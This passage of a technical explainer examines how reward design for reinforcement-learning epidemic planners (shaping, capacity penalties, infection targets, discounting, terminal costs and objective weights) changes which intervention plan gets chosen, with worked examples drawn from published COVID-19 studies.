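$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

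where $s'$ is the next state. When these extra rewards are summed over an episode, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is zero, all that remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can influence.

For example, let the potential be −0.01 times the number of infectious people, as a rough forecast of deaths, with $\gamma=1$. If the number goes from 1,000 to 3,000, then to 500 and finally to zero, the extra rewards are −20, +25 and +5. They add up to +10, as they would on any other path from 1,000 to zero. The learner is penalized immediately for a rise in infections, but it can't increase the total of the extra rewards by taking a different path to zero.

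Rewarding progress without penalizing setbacks can select a bad plan. In a well-known example described in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on Ng and colleagues' paper, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Similarly, a bonus for every weekly fall in infections, with no penalty for rises, could favour a plan that lets the outbreak flare up repeatedly.

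A non-zero potential at the end of an episode can change which plan looks best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. One brings a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other brings no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Shaping makes the unrewarded end state look better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.1. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it stops only because time has run out. In the epidemic example, a non-zero final potential would penalise the planner for anyone still infectious on the last day. A designer may well want that penalty, but it should be part of the stated objective rather than a side effect of shaping.

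Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential differences are the only form of shaping that is sure to preserve the best policies. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions against reading too much into this, since other bonuses can be harmless in a particular environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition for a known environment. A new reward $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function $\Psi$ satisfies

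$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. $\Psi$ is the value of each state under the new reward, so the condition amounts to checking that the same actions are still best everywhere.

Learners often stop before reaching the best policy, so it is useful for a change to the reward to preserve the ranking of all policies, not only the top one. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant preserves the ranking. Potential-based shaping does too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that shaping shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount. Neither change guarantees that the learner finds the same policy in a limited training time. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential affects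 how efficiently the learner improves, even though the best policy stays the same.

Changing an objective can change which plan it selects, even if the ranking of individual weeks stays the same. Squaring each week's infections is an example. Suppose plan A has 100 infections in each of two weeks, while plan B has none in the first week and 190 in the second. Plan B has fewer total infections (190 against 200), but plan A has the lower sum of squared infections (20,000 against 36,100). Squaring changes the objective by penalising peaks more heavily, which may be what a hospital manager wants.

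### How much a slightly wrong reward can cost

Most errors in a reward don't fall into these harmless categories. For example, a designer may know only that their estimate of a closure's cost is roughly right. Suppose the designed reward $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct reward $r$ at every step. Over $T$ undiscounted steps, the designed return $\hat J$ of any policy is then within $\varepsilon T$ of its correct return $J$.

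Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for the designed reward and $\pi^*$ the best for the correct one. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon T\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi^*)-\varepsilon T\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon T$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest designed return. Optimising the wrong reward therefore lowers the true return by at most $2\varepsilon T$. With discounting, $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves a related bound that uses an average distance between the two rewards instead of the largest gap.

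If the estimated weekly cost of restrictions may be off by up to $20 million in either direction, the chosen plan for a 52-week outbreak is at most $2.08 billion worse than the best one. The loss reaches that size only if the estimate is $20 million too low for the chosen plan and $20 million too high for the best plan in every week. An error of any size cancels out if it affects all plans equally.

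By the same reasoning, if the winning plan leads every other plan by more than $2\varepsilon T$, errors of up to $\varepsilon$ per step cannot have changed the winner. In the school example the lead is 55 points over 52 weeks, so errors of up to half a point in each weekly reward cannot change which of the two policies wins.

### Four plans for one outbreak

The four plans below are invented, and their costs cover only the interventions.

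| Plan | Infections | YLL | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 600,000 | 36,000 | 0 |
| Shielding the old | 550,000 | 21,000 | $0.5 billion |
| Intermittent limits | 250,000 | 15,000 | $3 billion |
| Long lockdown | 20,000 | 1,200 | $10 billion |

An objective that counts only infections or only YLL selects the long lockdown. An objective that counts only the cost of interventions selects no measures. An objective can select one of the two plans in the middle only if it combines health with cost.

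Suppose the authority puts a price $p$ on each year of life lost and minimises $p\times\text{YLL}+\text{cost}$. A more expensive plan overtakes a cheaper one when the price reaches the extra cost divided by the years saved. Shielding costs $0.5 billion more than no measures and saves 15,000 years, so it takes over at

$$\frac{\$500{,}000{,}000}{15{,}000}\approx\$33{,}000$$

per year. Intermittent limits would not overtake no measures until about $143,000, nor lockdown until about $287,000, so shielding is the first to take over. Repeating the comparison from shielding gives intermittent limits at about $417,000 ($2.5 billion for 6,000 years), and then lockdown at about $507,000 ($7 billion for 13,800 years).

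If the authority puts a price on infections instead, intermittent limits become better than no measures at about $8,600 per infection ($3 billion divided by 350,000 infections). Shielding beats no measures only above $10,000, where intermittent limits are already the better plan. Lockdown becomes the best plan at about $30,400.

| Plan | Wins when a year of life lost costs | Wins when an infection costs |
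|---|---|---|
| No measures | under $33,000 | under $8,600 |
| Shielding the old | $33,000 to $417,000 | never |
| Intermittent limits | $417,000 to $507,000 | $8,600 to $30,400 |
| Long lockdown | over $507,000 | over $30,400 |

Officials who value a year of life at $50,000 and those who value it at $400,000 would both select shielding. Raising the value from $400,000 to $520,000 is a much smaller proportional change, but it switches the selected plan from shielding to a long lockdown that costs twenty times as much.

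The range of prices per YLL in which the objective selects intermittent limits is also sensitive to their estimated cost of $3 billion. If they cost more than about $3.4 billion, the objective does not select them at any price, and the choice switches directly from shielding to lockdown at about $480,000 per YLL. An authority whose price is close to that range would gain more from improving its cost estimate than from debating the value of a year of life.

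No infection price selects shielding, because a mixture of two other plans leads to fewer expected infections for the same money. An authority that chose intermittent limits with a probability of one in six, and otherwise did nothing, would expect to spend $0.5 billion and have about 542,000 infections. Shielding costs the same and leads to 550,000 infections. The mixture is far worse on YLL, with 32,500 years lost against 21,000 for shielding.

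Shielding still has fewer infections than no measures and costs less than intermittent limits, so none of the other three plans beats it on both infections and cost. In a similar case from the 2014 survey, a mine owner prefers a site with some of each of two minerals, although no pair of prices makes that site the most valuable. Someone with such a preference needs either an objective that isn't a weighted sum or a method that can find plans no weighted sum selects.

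An authority that cares about years of life lost makes a simpler mistake if it writes its reward in infections, perhaps because its model has no age groups. Suppose it values a year of life at $100,000. With no measures, each infection causes an average loss of 0.06 years, so the authority prices an infection at $6,000. Its planner then selects no measures, and the lost years cost $3.6 billion. Shielding would have cost $2.6 billion, including both the lost years and the intervention.

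The conversion is exact for three of the four plans, since intermittent limits and lockdown also result in 0.06 years of life lost per infection. It fails for shielding, which changes who gets infected and lowers the figure to 0.038. A check that left out shielding would have found YLL exactly proportional to infections.

Raising the price of an infection doesn't lead the planner to choose shielding. Above $8,600 it switches to intermittent limits, and above $30,400 it switches to lockdown. With a year of life valued at $100,000, intermittent limits are $1.9 billion worse than shielding and lockdown is $7.5 billion worse. Even the best price selects a plan that is $1 billion worse. To get shielding, the authority has to include years of life lost in the reward or weight infections by age, which requires a model with age groups.

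## Adding limits, targets and a time horizon

A fixed penalty for each infection or year of life lost weights every unit of harm equally, but filling the last free intensive-care bed matters more than filling one when a hundred are free. Designers therefore add other terms to the reward, such as a penalty for exceeding hospital capacity or a target for daily infections, and they decide when the episode ends. Any of these choices can make a bad plan score well. Designers can often find such problems before training by calculating the reward for a few extreme days by hand.

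### Limits on hospital capacity

Iannucci and colleagues, whose lockdown charge grows with duration, use a flat penalty for exceeding capacity. With $y_t$ patients in intensive care on day $t$, the reward is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-P & \text{if } y_t>\text{limit}\\ -y_t-\kappa C_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $C_t$ is the charge for restrictions and $\kappa$ is its weight, which they set to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Their definition of the reward puts $P$ at 100,000 and the limit at 6,000 patients. The table scores five possible days with $\kappa=0.5$.

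| Patients in intensive care | Restrictions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5,900 | None | −5,900 |
| 5,900 | 30th day of full lockdown | −17,900 |
| 6,001 | None | −100,000 |
| 20,000 | None | −100,000 |
| 20,000 | 30th day of full lockdown | −100,000 |

Once the number of patients exceeds the limit of 6,000, each day receives the same penalty, however many patients there are and whether or not there is a lockdown. Leaving lockdowns unpenalized may help to end a breach quickly. But because only the days above the limit count, ten days with 20,000 patients score better than eleven days with 6,001. If no action can bring the number below the limit within the planner's time horizon, every action scores the same, so the objective doesn't favor acting over doing nothing.

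A long lockdown can also incur a larger daily penalty than a breach. With 6,000 patients, this happens from day 147 of a full lockdown at a weight of 0.8, and from day 236 at 0.5. At 0.2 it would take 588 days, longer than the 300-day simulation. On day 200 at a weight of 0.8, an increase from 6,000 to 6,001 patients raises the reward from −134,000 to −100,000, even though the lockdown is unchanged.

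Iannucci and colleagues report using a penalty of one million and a limit of 5,000 in their experiments. With those values, even at the highest weight, a lockdown would have to last 1,555 days before a day of it was penalized more heavily than a day of breach. The experiments therefore avoid this flaw, but a designer who copied the numbers from the definition could run into it.

Doyle, Cumming and colleagues (2024), in *When should lockdown be implemented?*, made the penalty rise with the excess. They compared four fixed strategies that tighten or relax restrictions when the number of hospital patients crosses set thresholds. Each strategy's total cost includes the term

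$$e^{2(\text{peak patients}-\text{capacity})}$$

with a capacity of 1,250 in most runs. The term equals 1 when the peak just reaches capacity, 7.4 when it is one patient higher and about 485 million when it is ten higher. The other costs add up to at most 1, so the penalty is in effect a ban. When Doyle and colleagues lowered the capacity to 1,000, it ruled out two strategies that peaked at 1,052. The term also ignores how long a breach lasts, since a hundred days at the peak cost no more than one.

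A penalty proportional to each day's excess accounts for both the size and the duration of the excess. Saeidpour and Rohani use one, but with their weights, a single patient above capacity for one day adds as much penalty as about 150,000 days of complete control. Ketcheson (2020), in *Optimal control of an SIR epidemic through finite-time non-pharmaceutical intervention*, derives the size of the penalty from the extra risk of death when hospitals are full, which he puts at 0.6 percentage points per infected person. This is much easier to defend than an arbitrary large number. However, his formula applies the full risk every day, so it counts the risk ten times for someone who is infectious for ten days.

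Enforcing a limit more strictly isn't always better for health. In two of Ketcheson's examples, a heavy overflow penalty kept infections almost constant near the limit, while a penalty one hundredth as large let them exceed it briefly. The plan with the smaller penalty kept restrictions in place until the end of the period and led to fewer infections overall.

Designers can also enforce a limit as a constraint instead of including it in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) treats limits as conditions that a policy must satisfy at every step. In *Infinite horizon optimal control of a SIR epidemic under an ICU constraint* (2023), an optimal plan under such a constraint can have five phases. The authority waits, imposes the strictest measures, relaxes them just enough to hold infections at the limit, returns to the strictest measures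 and then lifts everything. With a hard limit, designers don't have to choose a penalty for exceeding it, but they can't use it to choose between plans once an outbreak is so large that every plan would break it.

*Reinforced Epidemic Control* (2020) describes another approach, which ends a training episode with a large penalty when a threshold is crossed, to avoid spending training time on unreasonable policies. The penalty has to be larger than the total loss from continuing. If 40 weeks remain and each loses 5 points, continuing loses 200 points, so with a penalty of only 100 a policy scores better by crossing the threshold.

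### Replaying England's epidemic

Iannucci and colleagues fitted a model that includes vaccination and intensive care to England's recorded patient numbers, then used it to replay the epidemic with the planners' decisions in place of the government's. Before each decision, the planner updated its estimates from the latest patient numbers and simulated the next 100 days many times.

The study compared two kinds of planner. The first searched for three thresholds in the number of intensive-care patients, each triggering a stricter level of restriction. The second used Q-learning, a value-based method, to estimate the return from each level in each of 200 ranges of patient numbers. Each planner ran ten times at each weight.

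At the lowest weight on restrictions, both planners earned a higher total reward than the government's actual measures. A planner that chose at random did badly. At the two higher weights, the Q-learning planner earned more than the threshold planner, and its results varied less between runs. Iannucci and colleagues conclude that England could have reduced the strain on intensive care, with about the same overall burden of restrictions, by acting slightly earlier and lifting strict measures somewhat earlier.

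Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the planners, because the planners optimised the reward used for the comparison and the government did not. The planners also predicted the epidemic with the same kind of model that simulated it, whereas a real outbreak would differ from that model. All the main runs used the same capacity limit, so they show how the weight on restrictions changed the plans but not how the limit affected them.

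### Infection targets

A target can penalise an outbreak for being too small. In Beregi and Parag's main COVID-19 example, the daily reward is

$$r_t=-0.00026\,|I_t-5000|-\text{cost of measures}-\text{overshoot penalty}$$

where $I_t$ is the number of new infections that day. The overshoot penalty is 5 when infections exceed 7,500 and zero otherwise. A day with no infections and no restrictions scores −1.3, while a day with 5,000 infections under full lockdown scores only −0.15. If a free treatment cut infections from 5,000 to 2,000 a day, using it would lower the reward by 0.78.

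Beregi and Parag chose a target above zero because elimination is difficult, particularly when infections keep arriving from elsewhere. They suggest setting the target at a level that hospitals can manage, and say that a target of zero would represent the policies of New Zealand and China. But their epidemic equation doesn't include imported infections, so an outbreak that reached zero in their simulation could not restart. The reward would still deduct 1.3 points every day after that.

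If border controls could keep a real virus out, a planner with this reward would give bad advice. At a few hundred infections a day, it would relax restrictions to bring infections back up to 5,000 instead of eliminating the virus.

The target is useful because it partly makes up for the algorithm's short planning horizon. The algorithm plans only 12 to 14 days ahead, about two generations of infection, and most of the harm from a growing outbreak comes later. A designer could keep this benefit by putting a small penalty on every infection, so that fewer are always better, and an extra penalty on infections above the target.

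Saeidpour and Rohani go further and reward infection. They argue that suppression works best early in an epidemic and is hard to carry out where the public resists restrictions. When suppression isn't feasible, they want the disease to spread without overwhelming intensive care until the population reaches *herd immunity*, where enough people are immune for infections to decline without restrictions. With their $R_0$ of 2.3, about 57% of the population must be immune. Constant restrictions left the recovered share well below that, so lifting them could have started another wave.

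The reward has two versions. One, used only to compare two optimisation methods, grows with the share of people in the exposed compartment. Each infected person spends 3.4 days there on average, so without discounting this term depends on how many people catch the disease, not when. The main version grows with the share who have recovered and counts each of them again every day. In a 500-day episode, someone who recovers on day 100 therefore adds four times as much as someone who recovers on day 400. This favours fast spread, up to the limit on intensive care.

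Both versions keep rewarding infections beyond the 57% needed for herd immunity. The model also has no compartment for deaths. Everyone who leaves intensive care moves to the recovered compartment, so in the main version, patients who would in reality have died raise the score.

The case for rewarding herd immunity also depends on immunity lasting and no vaccine arriving soon. If immunity wanes, the authority has accepted the illness for a temporary benefit. If a vaccine is close, the authority could have reached the same immunity with far less illness. In Doyle and colleagues' simulations, the strictest strategy was most likely to be best when a vaccine arrived early and reached many people, and the authority gave priority to reducing disease. In Keeney's terms, herd immunity is a means objective. A simulation that penalises infections and runs for long enough already includes the benefit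 of immunity, so it needs no separate reward.

### Discounting and the last day

The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a step. A factor of 0.99 leaves 59% of the original weight after 52 weekly steps, but only 2.6% after 365 daily ones. Keeping the same yearly discount when switching from weekly to daily steps requires a factor of $0.99^{1/7}\approx0.9986$. The 3.5% a year common in health economics corresponds to a daily factor of about 0.9999. Doyle and colleagues found that their results held up under 3.5% a year, but this doesn't show that a learner's results would hold up under a daily factor of 0.99, which discounts the future much more steeply.

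The replay of England's epidemic contains such a mismatch. Both planners used a discount factor of 0.95, but the threshold planner applied it every day and the Q-learning planner applied it once per ten-day block. An intensive-care patient 50 days ahead therefore had 7.7% of the weight of one today in the threshold planner and 77% in the Q-learning planner. Iannucci and colleagues attribute the Q-learning planner's better results to its flexibility and more efficient computation, but its slower discounting may also have helped.

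Everything after the episode ends has a weight of zero, so a wave that the plan postpones past the last step counts as avoided. One of Ketcheson's examples shows how much this can matter, using the simple model without an exposed compartment, an $R_0$ of 3, an infectious period of ten days and 1% of the population infectious at the start. The authority can restrict contact for 100 days, and a full lockdown stops all transmission.

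If the reward counts only new infections during those 100 days, the best plan is a full lockdown throughout, which prevents all of them. But 99% of people are still susceptible when the lockdown ends. In the model, the outbreak then resumes and about 94% of the population eventually catches the disease, almost exactly as many as with no measures.

The usual remedy is a *terminal cost*, a charge at the last step for the harm still to come. Ketcheson calculates it from the shares of people who are susceptible ($s$) and infectious ($i$) on the last day. If nobody intervenes afterwards, the share who never catch the disease, $s_\infty$, satisfies

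$$s_\infty=s\,e^{-R_0(s+i-s_\infty)}$$

With this terminal cost and no penalty on restrictions, the best plan is to do nothing for about 27 days, until only a third of the population is susceptible, and then lock down fully until day 100. About 68% of people eventually catch the disease instead of 94%. *How Best Can Finite-Time Social Distancing Reduce Epidemic Final Size?* (2020) also treats reducing the epidemic's final size as a problem with a fixed end date, and its best plan also has a single period of restrictions that lasts until that date.

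Few authorities should follow the plan in Ketcheson's example. About 30% of the population would be infectious when the lockdown began, which would overwhelm any hospital system. The early lockdown also looks worse in the model than it might be in reality. After 100 days it leaves less than one infectious person per million, so a small country might have eliminated the disease. But the equations allow fractions of a person, so the outbreak always returns in the model.

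Setting a terminal cost also requires a forecast of what happens after the last step. Ketcheson assumes that no vaccine will arrive. If one arrives just after the lockdown ends, the authority can avoid the postponed wave, and the original plan may be right. The length of the episode matters for less extreme plans too. Doyle and colleagues compared four strategies and found that, over 360 days, one of two was always best, depending on the weight given to health. Over longer periods, up to 1,080 days, each of the four was best in some scenarios.

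Another remedy is to stop the learner from treating the last step as the end of the outbreak. A value-based learner normally assigns a value of zero to whatever follows that step. *EpidemiOptim* (2020), a software toolbox for optimising epidemic policies, supports time-unaware learners, which instead use their own estimate of the next state's value. A rapidly growing outbreak on the last day therefore still counts against the policy. This doesn't work for evolutionary methods such as Saeidpour and Rohani's, which evaluate each policy only by its total score for an episode.

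### Peaks, durations and rare disasters

Some objectives don't fit into a sum of separate daily rewards. Whether 800 patients today raise the peak, for example, depends on how many there were on earlier days. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a memory to the state. For a peak, the state includes the highest number of patients so far, $m_t$, and the reward penalises only increases in it:

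$$r_t=-\max(0,\,y_t-m_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=\max(m_t,\,y_t)$$

Starting from $m_0=0$, patient numbers of 300, 800, 500 and 900 give penalties of 300, 500, 0 and 100, which add up to the peak of 900. Nägele and colleagues prove that, for every policy, the expected sum of such rewards equals the expected value of the original objective, so ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise it. With a discount factor below 1, the penalties would no longer add up to the peak, and the planner could improve its score just by delaying the peak.

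In a test of the method, a simulated spacecraft had to land without going too fast. A learner penalized for its top speed found better compromises between a good landing and a low top speed than one penalized for the square of its speed at every step. Penalizing the square of each week's infections is probably a similarly rough way to keep an epidemic's peak low.

An objective that penalizes only the peak number of patients also has an unwanted optimum. After a peak of 900 patients, a second wave peaking at 850 adds no penalty, so preventing it does not improve the policy's score. Adding a small penalty for each patient on each day would fix this.

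The peak may also come after the restrictions end. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020) studies how to minimise the peak with one intervention of limited length. Under the best plan, infections reach the same maximum twice, once during the intervention and once after it. If the first peak were higher, the authority could lower it by starting slightly earlier with slightly stricter measures, while keeping the second below the old maximum. If training episodes stopped when the intervention ended, they would leave out the second peak, and the learned policy would follow a different plan.

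If an outbreak cannot restart, its duration can be expressed as a sum of daily rewards by deducting one point for each day on which anyone is infected. Imported infections make this harder, because a day without infections counts toward the duration only if the disease later returns. The state can then include the current number of consecutive infection-free days, and the reward can deduct one point for each of them when a new infection appears.

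Tail risk needs a different approach because a statistic such as the 90th percentile of cost isn't an average over runs. The probability of exceeding a fixed cost is easier to optimise because it is such an average. If the state includes the money spent so far, the designer can deduct one point from the reward at the end of any run that cost more than, say, £20 million. To minimise the 90th percentile, the designer can repeat the training with different limits and look for the lowest one that some policy exceeds in at most one run in ten. The flaw, as with the flat penalty on intensive care, is that the planner has no reason to limit costs further once a run has exceeded £20 million.

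## Training under different objectives and comparing the plans

Scoring a few extreme days by hand exposes some faults in a reward, but it can't show what a learner will do with that reward over a year of decisions. To see that, a designer has to train the learner on each candidate objective and compare the plans. The comparison is useful only if the objective is the only difference between training runs and the learner finds a good plan in each one.

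### Setting up the comparison

The designer first fixes the simulator, the actions, the information that the planner receives and the amount of training, because even a limit on one action can change the plan. Probert, Lakkur and colleagues (2019), in *Context matters*, trained a planner to shorten foot-and-mouth outbreaks among 4,001 simulated farms by choosing between culling and vaccination within 3 km of infected farms. Culling had to pause whenever too many carcasses were awaiting disposal. Under the same objective, vaccination was best in almost every situation when the limit was 12,000 carcasses or fewer, while culling was nearly always best when it was 18,000 or more.

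The designer then trains several times under each objective, each time with a different *random seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed affects the learner's initial settings and the actions it tries. If plans from two seeds under the same objective differ as much as plans from two different objectives, the difference between the objectives' plans may be due to chance.

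Finally, the designer scores every plan on every objective, using the same simulated outbreaks, and adds a few simple rules for comparison. The table below shows these scores for the four invented plans discussed earlier. Three of the plans are assumed to come from training, each on a different objective, and the fourth, "no measures", is the simple rule. Each entry is the cost of the interventions plus the harm valued at the price in the column heading, in billions of dollars.

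| Plan | $20,000 per infection | $100,000 per YLL | $600,000 per YLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent limits (trained at $20,000 per infection) | **8.0** | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| Shielding the old (trained at $100,000 per YLL) | 11.5 | **2.6** | 13.1 |
| Long lockdown (trained at $600,000 per YLL) | 10.4 | 10.1 | **10.7** |
| No measures (simple rule) | 12.0 | 3.6 | 21.6 |

Comparing the numbers within a column shows how much is lost by training on the wrong objective. An authority that values a year of life at $600,000 but trains its planner on infections ends up $1.3 billion worse off. Comparing numbers across a row is meaningless because the value placed on harm differs between columns.

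The table also provides a check on the training. Each plan should have the lowest cost in the column for its own objective, as the bold figures do here. If the learner trained at $600,000 per YLL had returned shielding instead of lockdown, its plan would have cost $13.1 billion on its own objective, compared with $12.0 billion for the plan trained on infections. This would prove that the learner had missed a better plan, even if nobody knew the best one. A simple rule with a lower cost than a trained plan on that plan's own objective proves the same thing, as long as the planner could have followed the rule. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since all the plans in the table could be poor.

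### Seven weights for one Italian epidemic

In *Real-time responses to epidemics*, Gemignani, d’Onofrio and colleagues (2026) trained planners on a model of COVID-19 in Italy while varying a single number in the objective. The model has a population of 60 million, starts with ten exposed people, and tracks groups such as asymptomatic carriers, people in quarantine and hospital patients. Every week for 52 weeks, the planner receives the size of each group and sets $L$, the share of people told to isolate, to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The model assumes 70% adherence and multiplies transmission by $(1-0.7L)^2$, so the three nonzero levels cut transmission by 32%, 58% and 77%.

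The planner minimises

$$C=\Lambda\,C_{\text{ind}}+(1-\Lambda)\,C_{\text{dir}}$$

where $C_{\text{ind}}$ is the indirect cost, meaning income lost because people are isolating or ill, and $C_{\text{dir}}$ is the direct cost of hospital care and deaths. A high $\Lambda$ gives priority to income. For each of seven values of $\Lambda$, Gemignani and colleagues trained a value-based learner with ten seeds, using the same training settings throughout.

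At $\Lambda=0.05$ the planner nearly eliminates the disease. It waits more than ten weeks, then imposes long closures at the strictest level, separated by short breaks, and hardly anyone needs hospital care. At 0.2 it waits about 15 weeks and allows a small first wave. It suppresses the outbreak with about six weeks at the strictest level, then alternates between levels 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.3 the strict period is shorter and some later weeks have no restrictions. Infections stop falling in the second half of the year, so deaths continue at a steady rate.

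At 0.4 the planner no longer keeps infections low. Hospitals fill, and demand briefly exceeds their capacity of 195,000 patients. The planner then uses mostly the mildest level to hold demand near that capacity until enough people are immune. At 0.5 it relaxes restrictions while hospitals are already full, which causes a second wave. At 0.6 it imposes strict but brief restrictions after demand has far exceeded capacity, and at 0.7 the epidemic is almost the same as one with no restrictions.

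The change from suppression to mitigation between 0.3 and 0.4 is abrupt, and Gemignani and colleagues call it a "razor blade" effect. It resembles the jump between corners in the hand calculations, where a small change in the weights leads to a very different plan.

The weekly switching at 0.2 is probably a side effect of the limited list of actions rather than a reason to switch restrictions weekly in practice. The paper's parameters imply an $R_0$ of about 1.95. Level 0.25 lowers this to 1.33 and level 0.5 lowers it to 0.82, so neither holds infections steady while nearly everyone is susceptible. A constant level of about 0.41 would, but the planner doesn't have that option. The model also has no penalty for changing the rules and assumes that people never tire of them, as the paper acknowledges.

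### Checking the Italian plans

The plan trained at $\Lambda=0.05$ has the lowest weighted cost of the seven but the highest unweighted cost, because its objective counts each dollar of lost income as five cents. At that weight, a plan that costs each person $10,000 in lost income and prevents nearly all illness has a weighted cost of only about $500. Weighted costs at different values of $\Lambda$ are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show which plan is better.

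The unweighted cost is more useful, because it is exactly twice the objective at $\Lambda=0.5$. The plan trained at 0.5 should therefore have the lowest unweighted cost of the seven. But Gemignani and colleagues report that the plans with ineffective mitigation, including this one, have unweighted costs at least as high as that of the effective plan trained at 0.4. If the 0.4 plan's cost is even slightly lower, training at 0.5 missed a better plan, though a small gap could also come from the discount factor of 0.99 a week, which gave later costs less weight in training than they have in an undiscounted total.

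Training at a series of weights also lets us check whether the learner found the best plans. If every plan is the best for its weight, raising $\Lambda$ can never increase lost income or reduce the direct cost. If either happens between two plans, at least one of them scores worse at its own weight than the other would, so the learner missed a better plan. The Italian plans broadly fit this pattern, as the epidemic gets worse with each increase in $\Lambda$.

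The results sometimes depended on the random seed. At $\Lambda=0.6$, the reward still varied widely late in training, and networks trained with different seeds chose noticeably different restrictions. The researchers kept the best-scoring network found during training. This is a sensible way to find a good plan, but readers see only one plan per weight and can't tell how many of the ten runs came close to it. The researchers also tested the chosen networks on 25 outbreaks that started with between 1 and 100 exposed people. These tests show how well the policies handle different starting conditions, but not whether training would produce the same policies again.

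The earlier *Optimal social distancing in epidemic control* (Pisaneschi, Tarani and colleagues, 2024) provides a better benchmark. It uses optimal control to calculate the whole schedule in advance. When health has priority, that schedule locks down early and hard for a long time and then lifts all restrictions, whereas the learned planner starts late and keeps closing and reopening. The learned planner's ability to react can't explain the difference, because the main simulation has no randomness and a schedule fixed in advance can do as well as any policy. The learner may have been limited by its four coarse levels or its discounting, or it may have failed to find the better schedule. The two schedules may also score almost the same, since very few people are infected in the first ten weeks.

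Gemignani and colleagues instead attribute the gap between the two methods to reinforcement learning optimising the cost of each step rather than the total. This is wrong for their own learner, which estimates the discounted sum of all future costs. Scoring both schedules on the same objective would show whether training had failed, but the paper does not report those scores. It also leaves comparisons with simple threshold rules to future work.

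### What a death costs in the Italian model

The label "direct cost" hides some strong assumptions about the value of life. Each week's direct cost per head of population is

$$\alpha_1\min(H,H_{\max})+p_y\times 365\,\omega\times 20\times\Delta D$$

The first term is the cost of hospital care, at most about $7 per person. In the second term, $\Delta D$ is the share of the population that died that week, 20 is the number of years lost per death, $\omega$ is the average wage of $625, and $p_y=0.151$ is the share of deaths under age 65.

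Unlike YLL, this formula values a lost year by the wages the person would have earned, and only for people who die before 65. A retired person's death adds no cost beyond their hospital bill. The model has no age groups, so the planner can't respond by protecting younger people. In practice, the factor $p_y$ reduces the cost of every death by 85%.

The paper's parameter table lists the $625 wage, $\omega$, as weekly, but the text describes it as daily. A weekly wage gives a plausible income of $32,500 a year, while a daily wage gives $228,000. The formula for lost income charges $\omega$ once per week of isolation, but the formula for the cost of a death multiplies it by 365 to get a year's income. This makes deaths seven times as expensive relative to lockdowns as they would be if both formulas treated the wage as weekly. An average death costs $689,000 as printed, or $98,000 with 52 weekly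 wages in a year.

The plotted results suggest that the code used something close to the smaller figure. The simulated virus's parameters imply that 5% to 7% of infected people die even when hospitals have room, not far below the 8.1% that the European vaccination study assumed for its oldest age group. With hardly any restrictions, at least 4% of the population would die. At $689,000 per death, this would cost more than $27,000 per person, but none of the plotted unweighted costs exceeds $14,000.

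The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to know which plan fits their values. The planner accepts up to $(1-\Lambda)/\Lambda$ dollars of lost income to avoid one dollar of direct cost. Multiplying this ratio by the price of a death and dividing by 20 gives the price of a year of life under each objective.

| $\Lambda$ | Learned plan | Price of a life-year, 52 wages a year | Price of a life-year, 365 wages a year |
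|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Near-elimination | $93,000 | $654,000 |
| 0.2 | Suppression | $20,000 | $138,000 |
| 0.3 | Weaker suppression | $11,000 | $80,000 |
| 0.4 | Mitigation at hospital capacity | $7,400 | $52,000 |
| 0.5 | Mitigation with a second wave | $4,900 | $34,000 |
| 0.6 | Late, brief restrictions | $3,300 | $23,000 |
| 0.7 | Near-inaction | $2,100 | $15,000 |

The plan for an authority that values a year of life at $50,000 falls between near-elimination and suppression if the code used 52 wages, but close to mitigation at hospital capacity if it used 365. The two plans result in very different numbers of deaths.

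Leaving out older people has almost as large an effect. Counting all deaths alike would multiply the price of a life-year by 6.6. At $\Lambda=0.6$, with 52 wages a year, the price would rise from $3,300 to about $22,000, a range in which the planner suppresses the outbreak. An official who took 0.6 to mean a mild preference for the economy would get late, brief restrictions largely because the formula leaves out most of the people who die.

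### Four objectives for vaccination

Beigi, Yousefpour and colleagues (2021), in *Application of reinforcement learning for effective vaccination strategies of coronavirus disease 2019*, compared four objectives for a vaccination planner, using a model fitted to the early outbreak in Wuhan. The planner chooses the share $u$ of susceptible people to vaccinate each day. The first objective minimises the total over time of

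$$w_I I^2+w_u u^2$$

where $I$ is the number of people with symptoms and the $w$s are weights. The second adds a penalty on the square of the number of exposed people. The third also penalises exposed people in quarantine, and the fourth adds a separate charge for vaccinating people in quarantine.

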